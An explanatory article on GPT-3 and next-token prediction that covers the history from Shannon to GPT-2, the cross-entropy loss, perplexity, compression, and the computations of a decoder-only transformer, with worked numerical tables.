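# GPT-3 and next-token prediction in decoder-only transformer language models

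## What are GPT-3 and next-token prediction?

GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters that the AI company OpenAI described in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI trained it on one task, next-token prediction, which means predicting the next piece of a text from the text before it. The trained model could also translate sentences, answer factual questions, do three-digit arithmetic and write news articles that readers had trouble telling from human ones. A user could get it to do any of these by typing suitable text for it to continue. Next-token prediction was used to train language models before GPT-3 and is still used to train newer ones.

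### The basic vocabulary

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones may take several, and punctuation marks count as tokens too. The context is the text the model uses for each prediction, and GPT-3's context could hold 2,048 tokens. A prompt is the text a user supplies at the start.

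The model has to run repeatedly to write more than one token. Suppose the prompt is "She filled the kettle and made a". The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the remaining probability is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

| Context | Likeliest next tokens | Token added |
|---|---|---|
| She filled the kettle and made a | cup (0.46), pot (0.31), fresh (0.05) | cup |
| She filled the kettle and made a cup | of (0.93), for (0.03) | of |
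| She filled the kettle and made a cup of | tea (0.81), coffee (0.12) | tea |
| She filled the kettle and made a cup of tea | full stop (0.52), for (0.21), and (0.09) | full stop |

After each step, the program adds the chosen token to the context and runs the model again on the longer text, so a thousand-token essay takes a thousand steps. The program can always choose the most likely token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same prompt may lead to "pot" one time and "cup" the next.

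A neural network computes the probabilities through a long calculation, and the parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training runs the network on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer at every position is the next token in the text. Using the model after training does not change the parameters.

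Developers now divide training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. The result is a base model. The second, post-training, covers everything afterwards, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The GPT-3 described in the 2020 paper was a base model. This affected how people used it, because a base model continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions.

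### From letter guessing to GPT-2

The idea of studying a language by predicting it goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After each wrong guess, Shannon gave the correct letter and the person went on to the next one. The person correctly guessed 89 of the 129 letters and spaces in one passage, or 69%. The mistakes clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

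Guesses improved with more context. In a larger experiment on samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the first guess was right 36 times in 100 when the guesser knew the two preceding letters, and 80 times in 100 when the guesser knew the preceding hundred. Shannon also noted that a record of the guesses can stand in for the text. If one writes a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each miss, a second guesser who thinks exactly like the first can rebuild the passage, so good prediction is a form of compression. From such results, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit of information per letter (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question), compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely and independent.

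Shannon's guesser had a lifetime of English to draw on. For decades, language models relied instead on counts from training text. An n-gram is a run of n adjacent letters or words, and an n-gram model is essentially a table of how often each word followed each run of n−1 words in the training text. Researchers typically used three-word runs, so the model predicted each word from the two before it.

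A table of counts can't cover longer sequences. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio et al. (2003) calculated that assigning a probability to every possible ten-word sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 words could take about 10<sup>50</sup> separate numbers. Almost none of those sequences appear in the training text. When a sequence is not in its counts, an n-gram model has to fall back on shorter ones, and it can't use similarities between words. Counting "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore doesn't help it predict a sentence about a dog running in a room.

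Bengio and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network. They gave each word in the vocabulary a list of numbers, between 30 and 100 in their experiments. The network used the lists for the preceding few words to compute a probability for every word that might follow. Training adjusted the lists and the network together. Words with similar roles tend to end up with similar lists, and similar lists give similar predictions, so training on one sentence about a cat also raises the probability of many sentences about dogs. The network predicted two bodies of text better than the best n-gram models of the day, but it needed far more computation. GPT-3 works in broadly the same way, with billions of parameters instead of millions and a context of 2,048 tokens instead of a few words.

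In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network that made long contexts practical. Its attention layers let the calculation at one position in a text draw directly on other positions, however far back they are in the context. GPT-3 and its predecessors are decoder-only transformers, in which the calculation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones.

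OpenAI released its first model of this kind, now known as GPT-1 (short for "generative pre-trained transformer"), in 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it for each task on labelled examples, adding little more than one output layer. The fine-tuned models set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, including answering questions from school reading exams and choosing the right ending for a short story. Each task still needed its own labelled dataset, and a small dataset could be inadequate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with only 2,490 examples, GPT-1 scored 56%, below the 61.7% of an earlier model.

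GPT-2, announced in February 2019, dropped the second step, fine-tuning. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Without task-specific training, it managed some translation, summarization, question answering and reading comprehension, but its scores were mostly poor. Brown and colleagues noted a year later that GPT-2 had scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and that its score on one test of conversational reading comprehension was by then more than 35 points behind the best. Fine-tuning still worked far better in practice.

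### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 has the same training objective as GPT-2 and much the same design. Brown and colleagues presented their method as GPT-2's, with a larger model, a larger and more varied dataset, and longer training. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) calls the two models "functionally similar". It summarizes a workshop that OpenAI and Stanford researchers held with others in October 2020, where participants found it remarkable that the new abilities had come merely from scale.

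Between 2018 and early 2020, the largest transformer language models grew from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion, was ten times larger. This comparison leaves out sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Earlier work suggested that prediction improved smoothly as models grew, and Brown and colleagues at OpenAI thought that the ability to pick up a task from a prompt might improve in the same way. To find out, they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and ran them on more than two dozen existing datasets and several new tests.

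The GPT-3 paper called this ability in-context learning, which means performing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. For example, a user who wants the French word for "apple" might write "bread: pain", "milk: lait" and then "apple:". The most likely continuation is "pomme", and producing it amounts to translating. GPT-2 had already worked this way, but the GPT-3 paper added a systematic comparison of three conditions that differ in how much help the prompt gives. Their names are now standard terms. The table compares them with ordinary fine-tuning, which the paper left to future work.

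| Setting | Worked examples of the task | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None, only an instruction in plain language | No |
| One-shot | One, together with an instruction | No |
| Few-shot | As many as fit in the context, typically 10 to 100 | No |
| Fine-tuning | Typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, used as training data | Yes |

Few-shot prompts generally gave the best scores, but Brown and colleagues thought that one-shot and sometimes zero-shot tests were the fairest comparison with people. Someone who hires workers online for a small writing task often shows them one example. Zero-shot tasks can be unreasonably hard even for a person. For example, a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash doesn't specify what the table should include or how to lay it out.

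For most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size in all three settings, and the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often widened too. GPT-3 matched or beat fine-tuned systems on some tests but did badly on others. Brown and colleagues used the word "learning" to cover both the possibility that the model learns a new task from the examples and the possibility that it only recognizes a task from its training.

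### GPT-3 as a product

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3, a service through which a developer's program sends text to the model on OpenAI's computers and gets the continuation back. OpenAI did not release the model's parameters for download, and access to the API was at first by application only. OpenAI (2020) described the service as "text in, text out" and told users they could "program" it by showing it a few examples, which is few-shot prompting. The company gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model: the income would fund research, few organizations could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

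OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft on September 22 for use in Microsoft's own products. By then, tens of thousands of people had applied for access to the API. Microsoft announced the licence as exclusive, but OpenAI (2020) said that developers would keep their access through the API, so the exclusivity cannot have covered ordinary use of the model.

Developers knew the base models as ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Their final prices ranged from $0.40 per million tokens for ada to $20 for davinci. OpenAI also sold versions trained further to follow instructions, such as text-davinci-003. OpenAI announced the retirement of both groups on July 6, 2023 and shut them down on January 4, 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of withdrawn models. Microsoft kept ada and babbage available on its Azure cloud service until June 14, 2024.

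OpenAI replaced the two smaller of its four old base models with babbage-002 and the two larger with davinci-002. In its description of davinci-002, OpenAI warned that base models "are not trained with instruction following". OpenAI set September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for both new models, and endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks when software loses support, records that they ended that day. OpenAI suggested gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini as substitutes, but both are post-trained, so a developer who wants a model that simply continues text, as the 2020 models did, now has to look elsewhere.

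Frontier models in 2026 are still pretrained to predict the next token, but they go through much more training afterwards than GPT-3 did in 2020. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers and train it further on human judgements of its outputs. They also use reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding. Most users therefore never interact with a base model directly.

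## What quantity does training minimise?

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, and adds more the lower that probability was. The formula follows from the aim of making the training text as a whole as probable as possible under the model.

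### From the probability of a text to the loss

A language model gives probabilities for one token at a time, but the chain rule of probability turns these into a probability for a whole text. For a text of T tokens, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>T</sub>, and with the vertical bar meaning "given":

p(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub>) = p(x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>3</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) × … × p(x<sub>T</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T−1</sub>)

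The rule is exact for any distribution over texts, so working from left to right introduces no approximation. N-gram models introduced one by cutting each context down to the last few words.

In the kettle example, the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.46, then "of" 0.93, "tea" 0.81 and the full stop 0.52. Multiplying the four gives 0.18, the probability that the sentence continues with "cup of tea" and then ends.

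Such products shrink fast. If every token in a 2,048-token passage had a probability of one half, the passage would have a probability of about 10<sup>−617</sup>, too small for a computer's usual number formats. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of manageable numbers. The logarithm rises whenever the probability rises, so the parameters that make the text most probable also make minus its logarithm smallest. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the loss:

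L = −(1/T) × [ln p(x<sub>1</sub>) + ln p(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) + … + ln p(x<sub>T</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T−1</sub>)]

The four kettle tokens contribute losses of 0.78, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.65, which average 0.43. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if its base is 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Deep-learning software usually uses nats, as Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) note in *Information Capacity*. Changing the unit only multiplies the loss by a constant.

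### One prediction in numbers

The network outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The table shows this calculation for an invented vocabulary of four tokens, in a text where the next token is "tea".

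| Token | Score | Exponential | Probability | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea (true) | 2.485 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| coffee | 1.386 | 4 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| soup | 1.099 | 3 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| sand | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The loss on this prediction is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. If the model had given "tea" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.105 nats, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.6 nats.

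The last column shows how fast the loss changes as each score rises. The loss equals the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, minus the true token's score. As any token's score rises, the first term rises at a rate equal to that token's predicted probability. For the true token, the second term also changes, at a rate of −1. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus 1 for the true token, and the predicted probability for every other token.

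Training moves against the gradient, so the score of "tea" goes up and the other three go down, "coffee" the most. If one step changed each score by the full amount in the table, the probability of "tea" would rise from 0.60 to 0.72 and the loss would fall to 0.32. In practice, training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters. It works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affects the scores, then changes all the parameters a little, averaging over many predictions. The gradient shrinks as predictions improve, and when the probability of "tea" is 0.9, the gradient on its score is only −0.1.

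### Teacher forcing

During training, the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, regardless of what it would have generated itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Suppose the training text continues "made a pot of tea". Even if the model gives "pot" a probability of 0.31 and "cup" a higher one, the context for the next prediction still ends with "made a pot". Shannon ran the letter-guessing experiment in the same way.

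Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) and its companion notes that a training example is a run of consecutive tokens. The input is every token except the last, and the target at each position is the next token, so a run of 2,049 tokens supplies 2,048 predictions. In training, the context always comes from the data, but when the finished model writes text, the context includes tokens it has already generated. Some researchers blame this mismatch for errors that build up in long outputs.

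### Why the loss can't reach zero

In the table above, training lowered the score of "coffee" even though it was a plausible next token. Each passage has only one actual continuation, so every other token counts as wrong. In passages where "coffee" does come next, training raises its score. Suppose that after a certain context the next token is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. Averaged over many such passages, the gradient on the score of "tea" is the model's probability for "tea" minus 0.7, so it is zero when the model gives "tea" a probability of exactly 0.7.

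The expected loss for this context is −0.7 ln p(tea) − 0.3 ln p(coffee). The table gives its value for four possible models.

| Probability of tea, coffee | Expected loss (nats) | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.611 | 0.778 |

The last two columns always add up to the expected loss. Write q for the true probability of each token and p for the model's. Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits the expected loss into two sums over the vocabulary:

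−Σ q ln p = −Σ q ln q + Σ q ln(q/p)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Since training can't change the entropy, it can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence, as The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* points out.

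Even a perfect model therefore has a loss above zero wherever a writer could have continued in more than one way. Shannon estimated this minimum loss for English at about one bit per letter. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody has access to the true distribution.

The best possible model also matches the true frequency of every continuation in text, not just the most likely one. The last three models in the table would all guess "tea" and be right 70% of the time, so counting correct guesses can't distinguish them, but their losses differ by more than a factor of two. Overconfidence increases the loss, and a model that gave "coffee" zero probability would have an infinite expected loss. How often a continuation appears in text doesn't determine whether it is true. If most writers repeat a certain mistake in a certain context, the best predictor gives that mistake a high probability.

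All this concerns the loss averaged over every text that might occur. A training set is a finite sample in which most long contexts occur once, each with a single continuation, so a large enough network could push its training loss close to zero by memorizing those continuations. Developers therefore measure the loss on text held out from training.

A trained network can also miss the optimum in ways that barely affect its average loss. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) imagine a training set in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model may then learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" and ignore the brand. If it gave "blue" its overall frequency of 1 in 1,001, its loss would be 6.9 nats higher on each Brand B sentence but only 0.008 nats higher on average across all the shoe sentences, which leaves little pressure to correct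 the shortcut. Liu and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Qwen3-4B, a small base model. On a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, it answered 13% correctly, but its most likely candidates included a correct answer for 32%.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

Developers often report the loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss in nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens has a loss of ln k and a perplexity of k, so a model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5 equally likely tokens. The perplexity on the four kettle tokens is about 1.5. Charts labelled "log-perplexity" show the loss itself.

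Both measures are averages per token, which makes them depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions for the same text, and each prediction is harder. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss in bits by the size of the text in bytes. In the usual encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte of 8 bits, so uncompressed text sits at 8 bits per byte. The conversion is:

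bits per byte = log<sub>2</sub>(perplexity) ÷ average bytes per token

A model with a perplexity of 10 and tokens that average 4 bytes needs 3.32 bits per token, or 0.83 bits per byte. A second model that uses 2-byte tokens and gives the same text the same total probability also needs 0.83 bits per byte, but its perplexity is only 3.2. Comparing their perplexities would misleadingly make the second model look much better.

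Bits per byte removes the difference in units, but the tokenizer can still affect how well a model learns. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on Wikipedia text with several tokenizers. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens gave better results than single characters for a network with 200,000 parameters, but worse results for one with 38 million.

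Changing units cannot correct for differences between test texts, because some texts are more predictable than others. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) ran the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on texts that included news articles from 2026 and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a partly invented language. The model scored 0.60 bits per byte on the news and 1.87 on the novel.

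The choice of test text can reverse the ranking of models. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the large training set of that name, compared models trained on three datasets, each cut to about 40 gigabytes. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts a passage's final word. Lower is better in every column.

| Training data | Pile test set (bits per byte) | WikiText (perplexity) | LAMBADA (perplexity) |
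|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.943 | 5.59 | 12.78 |
| CC-100 (filtered web text, English) | 1.329 | 8.27 | 11.78 |
| Unfiltered web text | 1.128 | 11.75 | 19.84 |

The model trained on unfiltered web text did better than the CC-100 model on the first test and worse on the other two. The Pile model had an advantage on the first test, whose text came from the same mixture as its training data. One response is to report many results instead of one average. The benchmark *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) does this by measuring how well models predict text from each of 546 domains.

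The problem now matters for AI policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI measured its published figures on held-out data from its own codebase. Another company's figures would be comparable only if it tested its models on the same data and adjusted for the tokenizer.

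### The loss as a code length

The loss in bits, summed over a text, is also the length to which that text can be compressed using the model's predictions. Shannon's trick of replacing correct guesses with dashes was an early hint of this. A method called arithmetic coding comes within about two bits of that length for a whole text.

Delétang and colleagues illustrate the method with the string AIXI, in an alphabet of only A, I and X. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the three letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. The first letter is A, which the model gives a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then divides this interval using the model's probabilities for the letter after A, which are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for I and 0.2 for X. The second letter is I, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. After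 two more letters, the interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341.

The width of the final interval, 0.019, is the product of the four conditional probabilities, which by the chain rule is the probability the model assigns to the whole string. The encoder needs only enough binary digits to identify a point in this interval. The first digit halves the range from 0 to 1, and each later digit halves what remains. Here the digits are 0101010, which is 7 bits, compared with 32 bits for four letters stored at the usual 8 bits each. A wider interval needs fewer digits, so more probable texts get shorter codes.

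To recover the text, a decoder runs the same model. At each step, it finds the letter whose stretch contains the encoded number, writes that letter down, and uses it as context for the next prediction. Each prediction can use only the earlier letters, as in next-token prediction.

A token with probability p takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits to encode. Doubling the probability of the token that occurs therefore saves one bit, as He notes in *tufazip* (2026). The four kettle tokens take about 2.5 bits in total. The entropy is the shortest average code length that any method could achieve, and the KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities are wrong. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. This is a mathematical identity, and it leaves open whether compressing text well requires understanding it.

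Conversely, any compressor can serve as a predictor if one treats the continuations it compresses best as the most probable. Delétang and colleagues generated text this way with gzip, a standard compression program, and got near-gibberish.

### Compressing images and sound with a language model

Delétang and colleagues also tested how well a language model compresses different kinds of data. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained on web text, books and code. They tested it on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces and recoded the images and sound as text characters, separately storing the bits that didn't fit. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of original size. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for audio.

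| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its parameters | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla than its results table does, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC on either set. The small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success to in-context learning, since it had to learn the patterns in each piece of data from the piece itself. They thought it possible but unlikely that the training data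 included some images or sound encoded as text.

The last row is a serious qualification, because nobody can decode the file without the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and the data it compressed was only one gigabyte. A model that large could save space overall only on terabytes of data or more. Greene did a similar calculation for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters. Its compressed files were much smaller than those of zstd, a modern general-purpose compressor, but with the parameters included, the total would be smaller only for datasets above about 2.9 gigabytes.

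The encoder can avoid sending most of the parameters by starting from a simple network and training it on the file while compressing it. The decoder starts from the same network and repeats the same training on the text it has recovered so far, so the two networks stay identical. He used this method to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.4 million, including the decoder and a 4.3-megabyte starting network. The result ranked second on a long-running text compression benchmark in September 2026.

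## How does a decoder-only transformer compute a prediction?

GPT-3 splits a prompt into tokens, represents each token as a vector of 12,288 numbers, and updates these vectors through 96 layers. It then uses the final vector at the last position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The prompt "2 + 2 =" is short enough to trace through every step.

### Cutting text into tokens

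GPT-3 uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which OpenAI built with byte-pair encoding. The method starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, so it can represent any text in any script. Each round then finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds it to the vocabulary as a new symbol. One round might join "t" and "h" into "th", and a later round might join "th" and "e". OpenAI ran 50,000 rounds, and the one remaining token marks the end of a document.

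Without restrictions on merging, byte-pair encoding uses part of the vocabulary for variants of the same word, such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". To avoid this, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, blocked merges between letters and punctuation but allowed a space to merge with the word after it. GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 words each.

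OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) lists the tokens for "2 + 2 = 4" in this vocabulary. The first four are the prompt.

| Token | "2" | " +" | " 2" | " =" | " 4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the vocabulary | 17 | 1343 | 362 | 796 | 604 |

The two 2s are different tokens because the second has a space in front of it. The network has to learn from its training text that both stand for the same digit.

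### Token and position vectors

The model stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary and one for each of the 2,048 positions in the context. The starting vector at a position is the sum of the two:

x<sub>t</sub> = (vector of the token at position t) + (vector of position t)

Training sets all of these numbers. Phuong and Hutter explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) that without position vectors, a transformer would treat a text as an unordered bag of words. Position vectors also limit GPT-3's context to 2,048 tokens, because the model has no vector for position 2,049.

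### Attention

The starting vector at " =" contains no information about the rest of the prompt, so attention adds that information. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of parameters to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions, and the better a key matches, the more weight the value at the key's position gets in the result.

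Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced this form of attention with the transformer. With the causal mask M written out, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the formula is:

Attention = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup> / √d<sub>k</sub> + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. Each entry of QK<sup>T</sup> is the dot product of one query and one key, calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The mask M is 0 where the key comes from the same position as the query or an earlier one, and minus infinity where it comes from a later one. The softmax works on one row at a time and gives later positions no weight, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero.

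The scores are divided by √d<sub>k</sub>, where d<sub>k</sub> is the length of a key, which is 128 in GPT-3. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent with a variance of 1, their dot products have a variance of 128, so their typical size is about 11. A difference of 11 between two scores would make one weight about 60,000 times the other. Almost all the weight would then fall on a single token, and the gradients would be too small for training to work well. Dividing by √128 brings the typical size back to 1.

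For a small worked case, suppose that a head has keys of length 4, so it divides by 2. The numbers are invented. At the " =" position, let the dot products with the four keys be 2.77, 1.39, 2.20 and 0. Dividing by 2 gives 1.39, 0.69, 1.10 and 0, and the exponentials of these are 4, 2, 3 and 1. They add up to 10, so the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. If the four values are (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (0, 0), the output at " =" is:

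0.4 × (10, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 10) + 0.3 × (10, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0) = (7, 2)

In this example, the first number measures whether the digit 2 is present, and the second measures whether a plus sign is present. The equals sign's position now has information about both. Real heads are rarely this easy to interpret.

The table gives the weights for all four positions. Each row adds up to 1, and the mask produces the zeros in the upper right.

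| Position | Weight on first "2" | Weight on " +" | Weight on second " 2" | Weight on " =" | Next token in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | " +" |
| " +" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | " 2" |
| " 2" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | " =" |
| " =" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | " 4" |

### Why the mask matters for training

The last column of the table shows the right answer at each position during training. At " +", the right answer is " 2", which is also the next token in the input. Without the mask, the network could copy that token from the input. Its loss would fall almost to zero, but it would be useless for writing text, because the next token doesn't exist yet at that point.

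The mask makes the output at position t depend only on the first t tokens, so the network predicts token t+1 without access to that token. A single pass can therefore make all 2,048 predictions in a training passage. Processing each beginning of the passage separately would give the same predictions, but the network would have to go through about 2.1 million token positions, roughly a thousand times as many as in the single pass.

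Brown and colleagues always trained on full 2,048-token sequences. They packed several short documents into one sequence, with the end-of-document token between them, and added no mask to separate the documents. The network had to learn that the text before this token was unrelated to the text after it.

The mask also reduces computation when the trained model generates text. A new token can't change the vectors at earlier positions, so the program can store their keys and values and run the network only for the new position.

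### The rest of the network

Each attention layer in GPT-3 has 96 heads with separate parameters, because a single head would average different kinds of information together. Some heads develop recognizable functions. Induction heads, for example, help a model continue a repeated pattern. Each head outputs 128 numbers per position. The layer joins the outputs of all 96 heads into a vector of 12,288 numbers, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the vector already at that position.

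A feed-forward block follows, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector to 49,152 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and shrinks the result back to 12,288. (The original transformer's function replaced negative numbers with zero.) The network adds this result too, so one full layer consists of two updates:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + FeedForward(Norm(x))

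Layer normalization (Norm) rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard average and spread, which keeps a deep network stable. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers adds its output to a running vector.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at " =" once more and takes its dot product with each of the 50,257 token vectors. These dot products are the scores, which the softmax turns into probabilities. If training has gone well, " 4" gets a high probability.

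Half of GPT-3's attention layers need less computation than the formula above gives. Brown and colleagues alternated dense layers, in which each position can use every earlier one, with locally banded layers, in which each position can use only nearby earlier ones. In a full context, a dense head compares about 2.1 million pairs of positions, while a head with an illustrative band of 256 tokens would compare about 490,000. Information from farther back can still reach a position through the dense layers.

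The idea came from Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*. Their sparse patterns make computation for n tokens grow as n√n instead of n². According to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), trained transformers often give most pairs of positions very little weight, which suggests that many of the comparisons are unnecessary.

### Counting the parameters

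The 96 heads use 128 numbers each, which adds up to the full width of 12,288. The query, key and value matrices of a layer therefore have 12,288² parameters each, and so does the matrix that combines the heads. The two feed-forward matrices have 4 × 12,288² each. The total is 12 × 12,288² parameters per layer, or about 1.8 billion.

| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
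| Attention | 96 × 4 × 12,288² | 57.98 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 96 × 8 × 12,288² | 115.96 |
| Token vectors | 50,257 × 12,288 | 0.62 |
| Position vectors | 2,048 × 12,288 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 174.59 |

The 96 layers contain 173.9 billion parameters, two-thirds of them in the feed-forward blocks. The model's total matches the 174.6 billion that Brown and colleagues list in an appendix and round to 175 billion elsewhere. This total counts the token vectors once, although the model uses them both to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens. A separate output matrix would raise the total to 175.2 billion.

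### Encoders and encoder-decoders

Some transformers have no causal mask. In BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, each position can use the text on both sides. Next-token prediction would be trivial because each position would have access to the next token, so Google hid about 15% of the tokens and trained BERT to fill them in. BERT suits tasks such as classifying a sentence, but it isn't designed to write long texts.

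Google's T5, from 2019, has both an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the input without a causal mask. The decoder produces the output one token at a time, using extra attention layers that take the encoder's vectors as input. During pretraining, the decoder learned to supply short spans that had been removed from a text.

In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained these designs on the same 168 billion tokens with roughly equal computation. They included a prefix decoder, a decoder-only model that removes the causal mask for the first part of the text and predicts only the rest. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on a set of tasks, before any tuning.

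| Architecture | Parameters (billions) | Share of tokens the model learned to predict | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, as in GPT-3 | 4.8 | 100% | 44.2 |
| Prefix decoder | 4.8 | 50% on average | 43.5 |
| Encoder-decoder | 11.0 | 50% on average | 39.9 |
| Random guessing | – | – | 32.9 |

GPT-3's design did best, though its lead over the prefix decoder was under one point. All three models scored close to chance on a second set of tasks, so the ranking depends on one benchmark. Its prompts are modelled on those OpenAI had tuned for GPT-3, which might have favoured similar models, but Wang and colleagues found that the choice of tasks mattered more than the prompts' wording. LAMBADA, the last-word test, closely resembles pretraining and accounted for much of the decoder's advantage.

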